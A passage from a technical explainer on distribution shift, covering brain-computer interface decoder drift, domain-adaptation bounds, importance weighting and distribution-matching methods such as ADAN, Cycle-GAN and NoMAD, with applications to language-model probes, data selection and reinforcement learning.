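A third possibility is that the recordings change only a little each day. Yesterday's decoder then gets most of today's recordings right, so the software can refit the decoder to its own output and repeat this the next day. This assumption rules out a sudden reversal of all the labels. But the inputs also need some structure for the decoder to follow, such as a gap between the recordings for "left" and those for "right". Without such structure, even slow drift can be undetectable in the unlabelled data, as when a user moves equally often in every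 direction and all the neurons' preferred directions turn together by one degree a day.

### What the terms would be for a language model

A probe fits this theory fairly well. The hypothesis class is the set of linear classifiers on the activation vector, and the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. After a model update, $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that one set of probe weights could achieve on the old and new activations. Even if $\lambda$ is low, the existing probe may not have those weights.

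The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. When Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs on each side, they add a term for sampling error:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the hypothesis class (its VC dimension, which for a linear classifier is the number of weights including the constant), and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a million prompts from each distribution and a $\delta$ of 5%, the term is about 1.4, so the bound is uninformative even if nothing has shifted. A random sample of 1,000 labelled target prompts is enough to measure a frozen probe's error to within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence. If those labels can be obtained, testing the probe directly is better than relying on the bound.

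The theory fits the chatbot itself less well. Its hypothesis class would be every function the network could compute with some setting of its weights. A class that large can probably distinguish almost any two collections of prompts, which pushes half the divergence towards 1. It's also unclear which distribution is the source, since the model was trained first on a huge body of text and then on a smaller set of example conversations. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses the prompts from the second stage as its source, and calls it an open question how much the first stage protects a model when users' prompts move away from those in the second.

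The loss function is also a problem, because counting every departure from a reference answer as an error would make almost every reply wrong. Two good summaries of the same contract, for example, may hardly share a sentence. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced a distance between distributions that works with other loss functions, but for a chatbot, someone still has to choose a loss that reflects the quality of a reply. If the loss is a judge's verdict, the proof above does not work as written, because two replies can differ completely and both be good.

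For a chatbot, $\lambda$ depends on whether one set of weights could serve both the old users and the new ones. A large network may well handle both contracts and short questions. But if "fix this bug" used to call for a snippet and now calls for edits to the user's files, no single response to those words suits both periods. The same is true of asking which team Messi plays for. Adding the date to the prompt would turn that concept shift into covariate shift, because the same question dated 2022 and 2026 would be two different inputs, each with a fixed answer. The model would still have to know the newer answer. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies shifts in variables that, like the missing date, affect the right output but can't be read from the text. Its bound depends on how strong their influence is, and inferring that strength again requires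 target labels.

Most long prompts have never occurred before, so the assumption of overlapping support fails for exact text. Models still answer many of these prompts well, so any useful overlap must be between kinds of task. A new request for a summary resembles thousands of old ones, but a request to run a company's accounts for a week with a dozen software tools may have no close counterpart in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, similarly says that broad pretraining reduces some shifts, but that language models introduce new ones through their prompts, tools and feedback loops.

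### Newer bounds for pretrained and generative models

Several recent papers try to avoid assuming overlapping support. As in the two-electrode example, an input that never occurs in the source has no correct output there, so concept shift at that input is undefined. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, therefore pair each target input with source inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the correct outputs within each pair. Their bound requires the model's output to change smoothly with its input. It also covers regression and can be estimated from data, but only with labels from both distributions.

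Wang, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, likewise use smoothness to bound the error of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on tasks outside the training support. They also trained a small GPT-2-type model on number sequences generated by hidden rules. Its error on new combinations of familiar rules fell as training covered more of the possible combinations, while its error on rescaled rules absent from training grew with the size of the change. The first result is encouraging for new tasks made of familiar parts, though these were toy sequences and errors built up over successive steps.

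*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Fang et al., 2025) studies models that answer questions about images. In place of the loss, it measures the statistical dependence between query and reply for the model's own replies, minus the same quantity for reference replies. It gives an upper bound on how much this measure falls under a shift, based on the distances between the old and new images and between the old and new text, plus terms for the outputs. Across 61 shifts, including blurred images, typing errors and translated questions, the bound correlated with the measured fall at 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57 for natural ones. The bound could help a developer decide which shifts to test first. But the tested version leaves out concept shift, because it assumes that the correct reply to a given input doesn't change. The full theorem has an extra term for concept shift.

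For generated text, support matters for outputs as well as inputs. If a pretrained model almost never produces a good reply to some kind of request, further training has little to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) analyses how much probability a model gives to good replies, and finds that a model trained to predict the next token tends to inherit its training text's coverage of a task. Poor coverage of a new use in the training text would then be a warning sign.

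Other researchers accept that some target labels are necessary and study how many are needed. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on adapting large pretrained models to a particular robot, uses the 2010 bound only as a "structural analogy". It notes that further training changes which data the model has learned from but doesn't bring the two distributions closer.

Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, consider a pretrained model with a small trainable adapter inserted between two of its existing parts. They illustrate this with photographs and clip art whose features inside the model differ only by a rotation and a shift. Learning that transformation takes far fewer examples than learning from scratch what a bed looks like. They prove that if more pretraining makes a simpler adapter sufficient, the model needs fewer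 labelled target examples. In their experiments, larger pretrained models did work with shallower adapters. The daily vector in T15's speech decoder has a similar role to the adapter.

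## Does reweighting the training data correct for the shift?

Importance weighting uses old labelled data in place of new data, giving more weight in training to examples whose inputs have become more common and less to those whose inputs have become rarer. Under covariate shift, this gives the right answer on average. But the weighting can leave very little usable data, and it doesn't correct for concept shift.

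### Why the weights work

Let $L(h(x),y)$ be the loss when the model $h$ gets input $x$ and the correct output is $y$. The target risk $R_Q(h)$ is the average loss on the target. Under covariate shift, $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both distributions, so

$$\begin{aligned} R_Q(h) &= \sum_{x,y} Q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,L(h(x),y) \\ &= \sum_{x,y} P(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,L(h(x),y) \\ &= \mathbb{E}_P\big[\,w(x)\,L(h(x),y)\,\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \end{aligned}$$

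The second line multiplies and divides by $P(x)$, so every target input must also be possible in the source. The last line averages over source examples, which have labels. Finding $w(x)$ requires only inputs, so the target examples don't need labels.

Suppose T15 is silent in 90% of his calibration recordings but later talks half the time. The decoder misreads 2% of silent recordings and 20% of those with speech, so its source error is 3.8% and its target error will be 11%. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for silent recordings and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for those with speech. The weighted source error is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20%, which equals the target error of 11%.

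Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used such weights in training. The developer minimises the weighted average loss on the source data instead of the ordinary average. As the data grow, the trained model approaches the best model of the chosen type for the target.

Reweighting depends on $P(y\mid x)$ staying fixed, and for raw neural recordings it often doesn't. When the hypothetical electrode's baseline rose by 10, rates of 30 spikes a second became more common, so reweighting gives the old examples with that rate larger weights. But those examples are still labeled "right", which is no longer correct, so the larger weights reinforce the wrong answer.

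### Estimating the ratio

Nobody knows $P(x)$ or $Q(x)$ for a neural recording, so their ratio has to be estimated. Researchers have developed ways to estimate it directly, because each distribution is hard to estimate on its own and, when one estimate is divided by the other, a small error in the denominator can produce a huge weight.

Kernel mean matching uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It weights the source examples so that their weighted average similarity to any given input matches the target's average as closely as possible. KLIEP, the method from *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, builds $w(x)$ as a sum of smooth bumps centred on target inputs. It sets the bumps' heights to maximise the average of $\log w(x)$ over the target inputs, while keeping the average weight over the source at 1.

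A developer can also train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in the estimate of the divergence in the previous section. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ came from the target, and it saw $n_P$ source and $n_Q$ target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

With equal numbers of source and target examples, an input that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being from the target gets a weight of 4. If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, every source example gets a weight of 0, leaving nothing to train on.

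### How much data is left

Even with exact weights, if a few examples carry most of the weight, the weighted average is about as noisy as an average of those few. A common rule is that $n$ weighted examples give about as precise an average as $n/\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ unweighted examples from the target.

Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean moves from 0 to $\delta$. Then

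$$w(x)=e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w^2]=e^{-\delta^2}\,\mathbb{E}_P[e^{2\delta x}]=e^{-\delta^2}e^{2\delta^2}=e^{\delta^2}$$

If $d$ independent features each shift by $\delta$, their weights multiply, so $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is $e^{d\delta^2}$ and the effective share of the sample is $e^{-d\delta^2}$.

| Number of features | Shift in each (standard deviations) | Effective share | What 10,000 examples are worth |
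|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 47% | about 4,700 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.67% | about 67 |
| 192 | 0.1 | 15% | about 1,500 |
| 192 | 0.3 | 0.000003% | less than one |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.004% | less than one |

The shift in the second row is small enough that even the best possible classifier would mistake source for target, or the reverse, 13% of the time. T5's arrays had 192 electrodes, and 4,096 is a typical length for an activation vector. Real features are correlated, which can make the loss larger or smaller, but the number of features still matters a lot.

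Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the same quantity controls the guarantees. For one fixed classifier, $m$ source examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and a largest weight of $M$, the true target risk exceeds the weighted source risk by at most

$$\frac{2M\ln 20}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\,\ln 20}{m}}$$

with 95% confidence. For 10,000 examples with equal weights, the square root is 0.02. If $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is $e^5$, as in the second row of the table, it is 0.30, which is too large to be much use for a classifier. They also prove a lower bound that grows with $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ in the same way, so a better proof wouldn't remove the problem.

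The weights of shifted normal distributions have no upper limit, but Cortes and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that requires only a finite $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$. Even this is infinite if the source is a normal distribution with a standard deviation less than about 71% of the target's, because the source then contains very few extreme inputs and those few get enormous weights. In a simulation with two features, weighted training still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples when the source was 0.3 times as wide as the target, but it learned quickly when the source was 0.75 times as wide.

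### Choosing how strongly to weight

Full weights are unbiased but noisy, and equal weights are steady but biased, so it makes sense to compromise between them. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, raise each weight to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where 0 makes all examples count equally and 1 keeps the full weights. *Multi-parametric Solution-path Algorithm for Instance-weighted Support Vector Machines* (2010) shows how to track the changes in a support vector machine as its weights move from equal to full, and applies the method to brain–computer interfaces. Many practitioners instead cap the largest weights, which isn't always safe. In Cortes and colleagues' simulation, capping the top 1% made the classifier worse because those weights were correct and important. Sorting the weights into groups and using each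 group's average worked better than the full weights.

The developer still has to choose $\gamma$. The usual method is cross-validation, which trains on part of the labelled data, measures the error on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out. Under covariate shift, this finds the best $\gamma$ for the source rather than the target. Sugiyama and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each held-out error by its importance weight. When the developer holds out one example and trains on the other $n-1$, the held-out example is a fresh draw from the source. By the identity above, its expected weighted loss therefore equals the target risk of the model trained on $n-1$ examples. This holds for any loss, model and training method.

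In a simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve, with the target inputs to the right of most training inputs. Choosing $\gamma$ by ordinary cross-validation gave an average squared error of 0.356. Weighted cross-validation gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 from the best choice of $\gamma$ in each run.

But the validation score is also a weighted average, so it can be as noisy as weighted training. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing settings without target labels, across many methods and data sets. The weighted score had a correlation of 0.56 with the true target accuracy, and a score near 1 could go with an accuracy anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

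### What happened with EEG

Sugiyama and colleagues tried the method on 14 EEG data sets from five people. A linear classifier used two to six features per trial to decide which of two movements the person was imagining. The labelled training trials came from one session. They computed the weights from unlabelled trials in the first half of a later session and tested the classifier on the second half. They estimated the ratio by fitting a normal distribution to each set of inputs.

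When $\gamma$ was chosen by weighted cross-validation, weighting beat the unweighted classifier on five data sets, lost on one and tied on eight. The average error fell from 19.6% to 18.9%. Almost all of this improvement came from one person, whose error in one session fell from 22.5% to 17.5%. With a perfect choice of $\gamma$, the average would have been 18.2%. So weighting helped little here, even under the favourable conditions of few features and a simple model.

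*A framework of adaptive brain computer interfaces*, by Li, Koike and Sugiyama of the same group, added spatial filters, which combine electrodes to separate the classes. *Application of Covariate Shift Adaptation Techniques in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, by Li, Kambara and colleagues (2010), then combined weighting with bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and pools their votes. On data from a public competition, the method compared favourably with the entrants' methods, and bagging made the results more stable, as one would expect if noisy weights were the main weakness. Li, Kambara and colleagues also reported success in an online experiment.

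Most later EEG work used methods other than reweighting. Cecotti and colleagues call reweighting a foundational approach, but the three main strategies in their 2025 review are finding stable features, normalising new data to a reference, and updating the classifier continuously. When weighting is still used, it is often in a looser form. According to the review *Application of Transfer Learning in EEG Decoding Based on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, many methods that reuse old EEG data weight it by some measure of its similarity to the new data. *Calibration-free online test-time adaptation for electroencephalography motor imagery decoding* (2023) describes an alternative, matching the covariances of the signals, as common because it is simple and effective.

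Lalou and colleagues' results suggest why. On an EEG data set with four kinds of imagined movement and 253 features, a classifier trained only on source data was right 55% of the time, compared with 64% for one trained on labelled target data.

| Method on the EEG data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55% |
| Weights from a source-against-target classifier | 56% |
| Weights from KLIEP | 55% |
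| Weights from kernel mean matching | 52% |
| Weights from two fitted normal distributions | 25% |
| Matching covariances (CORAL) | 62% |
| Matching means and covariances (linear optimal transport) | 61% |

Fitting normal distributions worked tolerably for Sugiyama and colleagues with six features or fewer. With 253 features, the covariance matrix has more than 32,000 separate entries to estimate from fewer than 300 trials, and the result is no better than guessing. The other weighting methods did little harm, partly because tuning often chose nearly equal weights. The two matching methods change the recordings themselves, so they can help when $P(y\mid x)$ has changed in the raw signal.

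### Two cases where weights do little

Covariate shift biases a model only if the model can't represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs. If the true relationship between firing rate and velocity is a straight line and the decoder fits a straight line, the same line is best at every firing rate, so it doesn't matter which rates are common. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) proves more generally that if a model can represent the true $P(y\mid x)$, the true parameters have the lowest expected log loss at each input, and therefore under any distribution of inputs. Ordinary training converges on those parameters, and weighting only adds noise. If the true relationship is a curve, the best straight line depends on where most of the inputs are, and weights can help.

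Reweighting can also fail when a neural network is large enough to fit all its training data. Once the loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 5 changes almost nothing. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The importance weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. Penalising large network weights restored some of it. Earlier theory had suggested a similar result. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly and trains on the usual logistic loss, it ends up at the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the importance weights.

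Later research narrowed this conclusion. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the failure to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. The weights kept their influence when the loss fell more slowly for examples the model already got right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, review methods that estimate the weights and train the predictor together. Lalou and colleagues found a similar pattern without deep networks. Weighting hardly helped a flexible classifier on simulated covariate shift but significantly improved a linear one.

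A language model in pretraining is far from fitting all its data. It typically trains on most documents only once or a few times, and its loss stays well above zero. Changing how often it trains on each kind of text therefore affects what it learns.

### Where language models use the idea

In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) select pretraining data from a large collection of raw text to match a smaller sample of the kind of text they want. They reduce each document to counts of its words and word pairs, sorted into 10,000 buckets, and fit a simple probability model to each collection. A document's weight is its probability under the model of the wanted text divided by its probability under the model of the raw text, and they draw documents at random with these weights. When they continued pretraining for specific fields,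 the selected data worked about as well as data chosen by experts. For general models trained from scratch, it raised average scores on a set of language tests by 2 to 2.5 percentage points over random selection.

Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) use even coarser features in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*. They sort general text into clusters and sample each cluster as often as it appears in a small specialist collection. Models trained this way did better on the specialist tasks. Coarse features keep the weights from becoming extreme, but they don't capture differences within a cluster.

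*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier to distinguish good examples of instructions and explanations from ordinary web text, much as in the odds formula above. But it keeps only the top-scoring 10% of documents, which selects for quality rather than trying to reproduce a target distribution.

Data selection can adapt a model to drift because it changes what the model learns, but the developer needs a sample of the new use and has to train the model again. Data selection can't correct concept shift. If Messi plays in Paris in all the old documents, no reweighting of them will teach the model that he now plays in Miami.

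*Reusing replies in reinforcement learning.* In this kind of training, a model writes replies, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use one batch of replies for several updates, so the later updates learn from text that an older version of the model wrote. To correct for this, they weight a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

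where $\pi$ is the probability that a version of the model gives to the text, $y_t$ is the reply's token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Both models give their probabilities directly, so there's no ratio to estimate. But the variance problem returns, with tokens in place of features. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective share is roughly $e^{-0.0025T}$. That is 8% for replies of 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for replies of 4,000.

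Common algorithms therefore use a separate ratio for each token and limit its influence once it moves too far from 1. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that these ratios add noise that builds up over long replies and can make training collapse. They instead use the geometric mean of the ratios over the whole reply, and found training more stable, especially for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

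Even probabilities treated as known can be slightly wrong. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, point out that the fast software that generates the replies and the software that trains the model can give different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. They correct for the difference with another ratio, which they cap.

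These ratios correct the estimate that guides each update, but they don't adapt the model to drift in its users' requests, because the distribution of prompts doesn't appear in the formula.

If a model fails on one input in ten million, testing it on 65,000 random inputs will almost certainly find nothing. A tester can draw inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common, then weight each failure by the ratio of the input's probability in ordinary use to its probability in the test. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using about 65,000 model runs per estimate. Weighted sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's activations, and both did better than plain random sampling.

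This leaves the model unchanged. The estimate also applies only to the input distribution that the tester used to compute the weights. Wu and Hilton specified that distribution exactly with a formula in their experiments, but nobody can write such a formula for users' real prompts. For failures that aren't too rare, testers can sample real prompts directly by replaying recent conversations, as OpenAI does, without needing weights.

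## Can matching distributions repair a decoder without labels?

Distribution matching transforms the new recordings so that their distribution resembles that of the old ones, then feeds them to the old decoder. Like importance weighting, which instead changes how much each old example counts, it needs no labels from the new day. In principle, it can undo a change in tuning. Some of these methods have kept old decoders accurate for months in tests on monkeys. In a larger comparison, though, the same methods usually did worse than guessing the average movement.

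### Averages, covariances and factors

The simplest version is recentring, which subtracts the change in each electrode's average rate and leaves the decoder's weights frozen. It relies on the user's average intention staying the same. Suppose an electrode fires at 30 spikes a second for right and 10 for left, and the user wanted each half the time during calibration, for an average of 20. In a later session he wants right 90% of the time, so the average rises to 28, although nothing in the brain or the device has changed. Recentring subtracts 8, so the decoder receives 22 for right and 2 for left, and it moves the cursor right at 20% of the proper speed and left at 180%. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by using only recordings of T5 at rest, which means they knew something about his intention.

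A fuller match includes the covariances, which describe how the electrodes vary together. If the old recordings have mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and the new ones have $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$, the map

$$x \mapsto \mu_0 + A(x-\mu_k), \qquad A = \Sigma_0^{1/2}\, O\, \Sigma_k^{-1/2}$$

gives the new recordings the old mean and covariance. But it does so for *any* rotation or reflection $O$. The match fixes the size and shape of the cloud of recordings and says nothing about which way round the cloud should go. Setting $O$ to the identity, which adds no rotation, is reasonable if the drift is small. The covariance matching that beat reweighting in Lalou and colleagues' EEG comparison works in roughly this way.

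Factor analysis can find the rotation by using the electrodes' identities. It describes the activity of $d$ electrodes as a mixture of $k$ hidden factors:

$$X = LF + \varepsilon$$

Each column of $X$ is one moment's recording, $F$ holds the factors at each moment, and the $d \times k$ loading matrix $L$ gives the strength with which each electrode reflects each factor. The velocity decoder reads $F$ instead of $X$. The factors have no natural axes, since $LF = (LO)(O^\top F)$ for any rotation $O$, so fits from two days can differ by a rotation even if the brain hasn't changed. On a new day the software fits new loadings $L_k$ and then finds the rotation that brings them closest to the old ones, which is called the Procrustes problem:

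$$O^* = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert L_0 - L_k O \rVert^2$$

The solution has a closed form, $O^* = UV^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $L_k^\top L_0$. The velocity decoder stays frozen and takes the rotated factors as input.

All this assumes that some electrodes still record the same neurons, so that their rows of $L$ should agree across days. In *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020) therefore repeatedly drop the electrodes whose rows differ most and fit the rotation to the rest. When they tested the method on monkeys controlling a cursor, the monkeys recovered proficient control across multiple days, and the method could outperform supervised recalibration. This live test is valuable evidence because researchers tested the more complex methods below only on stored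 recordings, where a user can't react to the decoder's errors.

### Features that don't reveal the day

Neural networks can match more than means and covariances. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network with three parts: a feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$, a label predictor with weights $\theta_y$, and a domain classifier with weights $\theta_d$ that guesses whether a set of features came from the source or the target. Training looks for a solution to

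$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \ L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \eta\, L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

where $L_y$ is the loss on the labelled source data, $L_d$ is the domain classifier's loss, and $\eta$ sets the balance. The maximisation makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. The minimisation looks for features that predict the labels well but leave even that classifier unable to tell source from target.

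*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) does this in a single ordinary training run by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the training signal that comes back by $-\eta$. As a result, the signal that improves the domain classifier also makes the features less useful for telling the domains apart.

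This lowers the source error and the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound together, but it doesn't control the last term, $\lambda$, which is large when no single classifier suits both distributions. It also retrains the whole decoder, so the developer has to keep the old labelled data.

Zhang, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of training to speech in *ALIGN*, using recordings from T15 and from T12, another person with ALS. Their network converts neural activity into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and a language model turns those into words. For T12, they trained on 12 labelled sessions and unlabelled recordings from four later ones, then tested on the seven sessions after those. On the first test session, 46.5% of words were wrong, compared with 60.0% for a similar network without their additions.

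One of those additions was stretching the recordings in time to imitate faster and slower speech, but most of the benefit came from the adversarial part. Removing the adversarial part raised the phoneme error rate on validation data from 26.3% to 32.0%, while removing the stretching raised it only to 27.7%.

The T15 test had only five labelled sessions. The word error rate was 45% after 71 days and 72% after 86 days, compared with 51% and 99% for an older type of network. An interface with a 72% error rate is of little use. Both networks also adapted to their own output during the test, a technique the next section covers. The method still relied on some labels, because Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using labelled sentences from the target sessions.

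### Correcting the recordings for a frozen decoder

Other adversarial methods leave the decoder unchanged and train a separate network to correct its input. *Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Stable Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Farshchian, Gallego and colleagues, 2018) describes one called ADAN. It starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reduces the firing rates from 96 electrodes to 10 numbers, and a second network predicts muscle activity from those numbers. Farshchian and colleagues train the autoencoder on recordings from the first day, "day 0", so it reconstructs those recordings well and later ones poorly.

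On a later day, a correction network transforms the new recordings. Training adjusts a copy of the autoencoder to widen the gap between its reconstruction errors on the old recordings and on the corrected new ones, and adjusts the correction network to reduce the copy's errors on the corrected recordings. The original autoencoder and the muscle predictor stay frozen.

Farshchian and colleagues tested this on five sessions over 16 days with one monkey, which pushed against a box to control a cursor. ADAN did better than both matching means and covariances and canonical correlation analysis, which requires time-aligned recordings of the same movements from both days.

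Ma and colleagues found ADAN sensitive to its training settings and tried another design, Cycle-GAN. It has two correction networks: $G_1$ turns new recordings into old-looking ones and $G_2$ does the reverse, each with its own discriminator. Besides the adversarial losses, training penalises any change after a round trip:

$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_1(G_2(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_2(G_1(z)) - z\rVert_1$$

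Here $x$ is an old recording and $z$ is a new one. Cycle-GAN works directly on the firing rates, so it can go in front of almost any existing decoder.

The tests used seven data sets from the six monkeys described earlier. A decoder refitted on the same day scored an $R^2$ of about 0.72. One day after calibration, an old decoder scored 0.02 lower than a refitted one with Cycle-GAN, 0.06 lower with ADAN and 0.11 lower with factor analysis. These gaps grew with time. In one monkey's data, including the pauses between trials widened them to 0.05, 0.14 and 0.18. Cycle-GAN needed 20 to 40 trials and about 98 seconds of training. But Ma and colleagues kept whichever version of each network gave the best decoding on held-out trials, and measuring decoding performance requires labels.

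For the monkey with the longest record, matching reduced a measure of the distance between two days' recordings from 1.42 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 between parts of a single session. Decoding was still usually worse than with a refitted decoder, especially after long gaps. Ma and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have changed how they performed the tasks.

One electrode had lost its neuron by day 95, and both ADAN and Cycle-GAN generated activity for it similar to the original activity. That helps a decoder that relies on the missing signal, but it also means corrected recordings can look normal when an electrode is no longer picking up what it used to.

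### Matching how activity changes over time

ADAN and Cycle-GAN treat each moment's recording separately. NoMAD, introduced in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025), also uses the order of the recordings. On day 0, the researchers train a recurrent network to model how neural activity changes over time. The network carries an internal state from one moment to the next, and the researchers then fit a linear decoder to predict movement from that state.

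On a later day, the recurrent network and the decoder stay frozen. Training fits only a small input network and the layers that link the model to individual electrodes. The training aims to give the internal states the same means and covariances as on day 0. It also aims to make the model's predicted firing rates fit the spikes recorded on the new day, which penalizes matching the statistics by discarding the recordings' content.

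Karpowicz and colleagues tested every ordered pair of sessions from each of two monkeys. One monkey produced wrist forces in 20 sessions over 95 days (380 pairs), and the other reached for targets in 12 sessions over 38 days (132 pairs). A pair counts as a failure if its $R^2$ is negative.

| Method | Wrist force: same day | Other days | Failures | Reaching: same day | Other days | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
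| No matching | 0.84 | below 0 | 223 | 0.83 | below 0 | 78 |
| Factor analysis | 0.75 | 0.59 | 51 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 53 |
| ADAN | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 15 |
| NoMAD | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0 |

The scores are medians. Karpowicz and colleagues also estimated that the signal-to-noise ratio of NoMAD's output halved in 209 days for wrist force and 58 days for reaching. They matched each session directly to day 0 because matching through the sessions in between made factor analysis worse.

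Ma and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the NoMAD paper, argued that much of NoMAD's advantage came from its better smoothing of noisy spikes. The same-day scores support this, since NoMAD was ahead before there was any drift to correct. But NoMAD also lost the least between days. Its median fell by 0.06 for wrist force and 0.14 for reaching, while ADAN's fell by 0.27 and 0.45. NoMAD's model of how activity changes may therefore also improve the match, by ruling out matches in which activity would change in ways not seen on day 0. The comparison may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage, because it used shorter time bins than their developers had.

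There is some human evidence too, although it covers hours rather than months. In two stored sessions with a man known as T11, NoMAD's median $R^2$ was 0.66 and 0.79, compared with 0.32 and 0.49 for an ordinary decoder left unchanged.

### Why did the same methods fail on 1,356 pairs?

In *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own on 1,356 pairs of sessions. Both sessions in a pair came from the same monkey. Their results look very different from those of Karpowicz and colleagues.

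| Method | Knows each new trial's target? | Pairs with negative $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' method | yes | 6.8% |
| The same method without the targets | no | 43.0% |
| The same model with no matching | no | 49.4% |
| ADAN | no | 62.2% |
| NoMAD | no | 65.6% |
| Factor analysis | no | 71.8% |

The mix of monkeys explains part of the difference. One monkey, V, had 41 sessions, which supply 820 of the pairs, or 60%. Its recordings were hard for every method, and even Zhao and colleagues' new method averaged an $R^2$ of only 0.16 on them. V and another difficult monkey, L, together supply 68% of the pairs, so NoMAD's failure rate is about what one would expect if it failed on nearly all of those pairs and few others. On a third monkey, NoMAD and the new method tied at an $R^2$ of 0.64. The two monkeys from NoMAD's original tests contribute only 256 pairs.

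Zhao and colleagues also used 20% of each new session's trials for adaptation, about 40 trials for V, while Karpowicz and colleagues gave NoMAD all the available data from a session. V's and L's recordings also came from three brain areas, and the number of usable channels varied widely between sessions, from 55 to 255 for L.

The bigger issue is that the winning method uses target labels. It sorts the new trials by which target the monkey was reaching for and matches each group to the old recordings for the same target. The average $R^2$ was 0.371 with these labels but 0.184 without them, only slightly better than the 0.158 with no matching. Nearly 90% of the improvement therefore depended on the labels.

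Anyone with those labels could also refit the decoder, as T15's software does every day. The comparison didn't include a decoder refitted on the same 40 or so trials, so it doesn't show whether matching is the best use of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be hard to use for continuous control, where nobody supplies the targets.

### Matching the wrong way round

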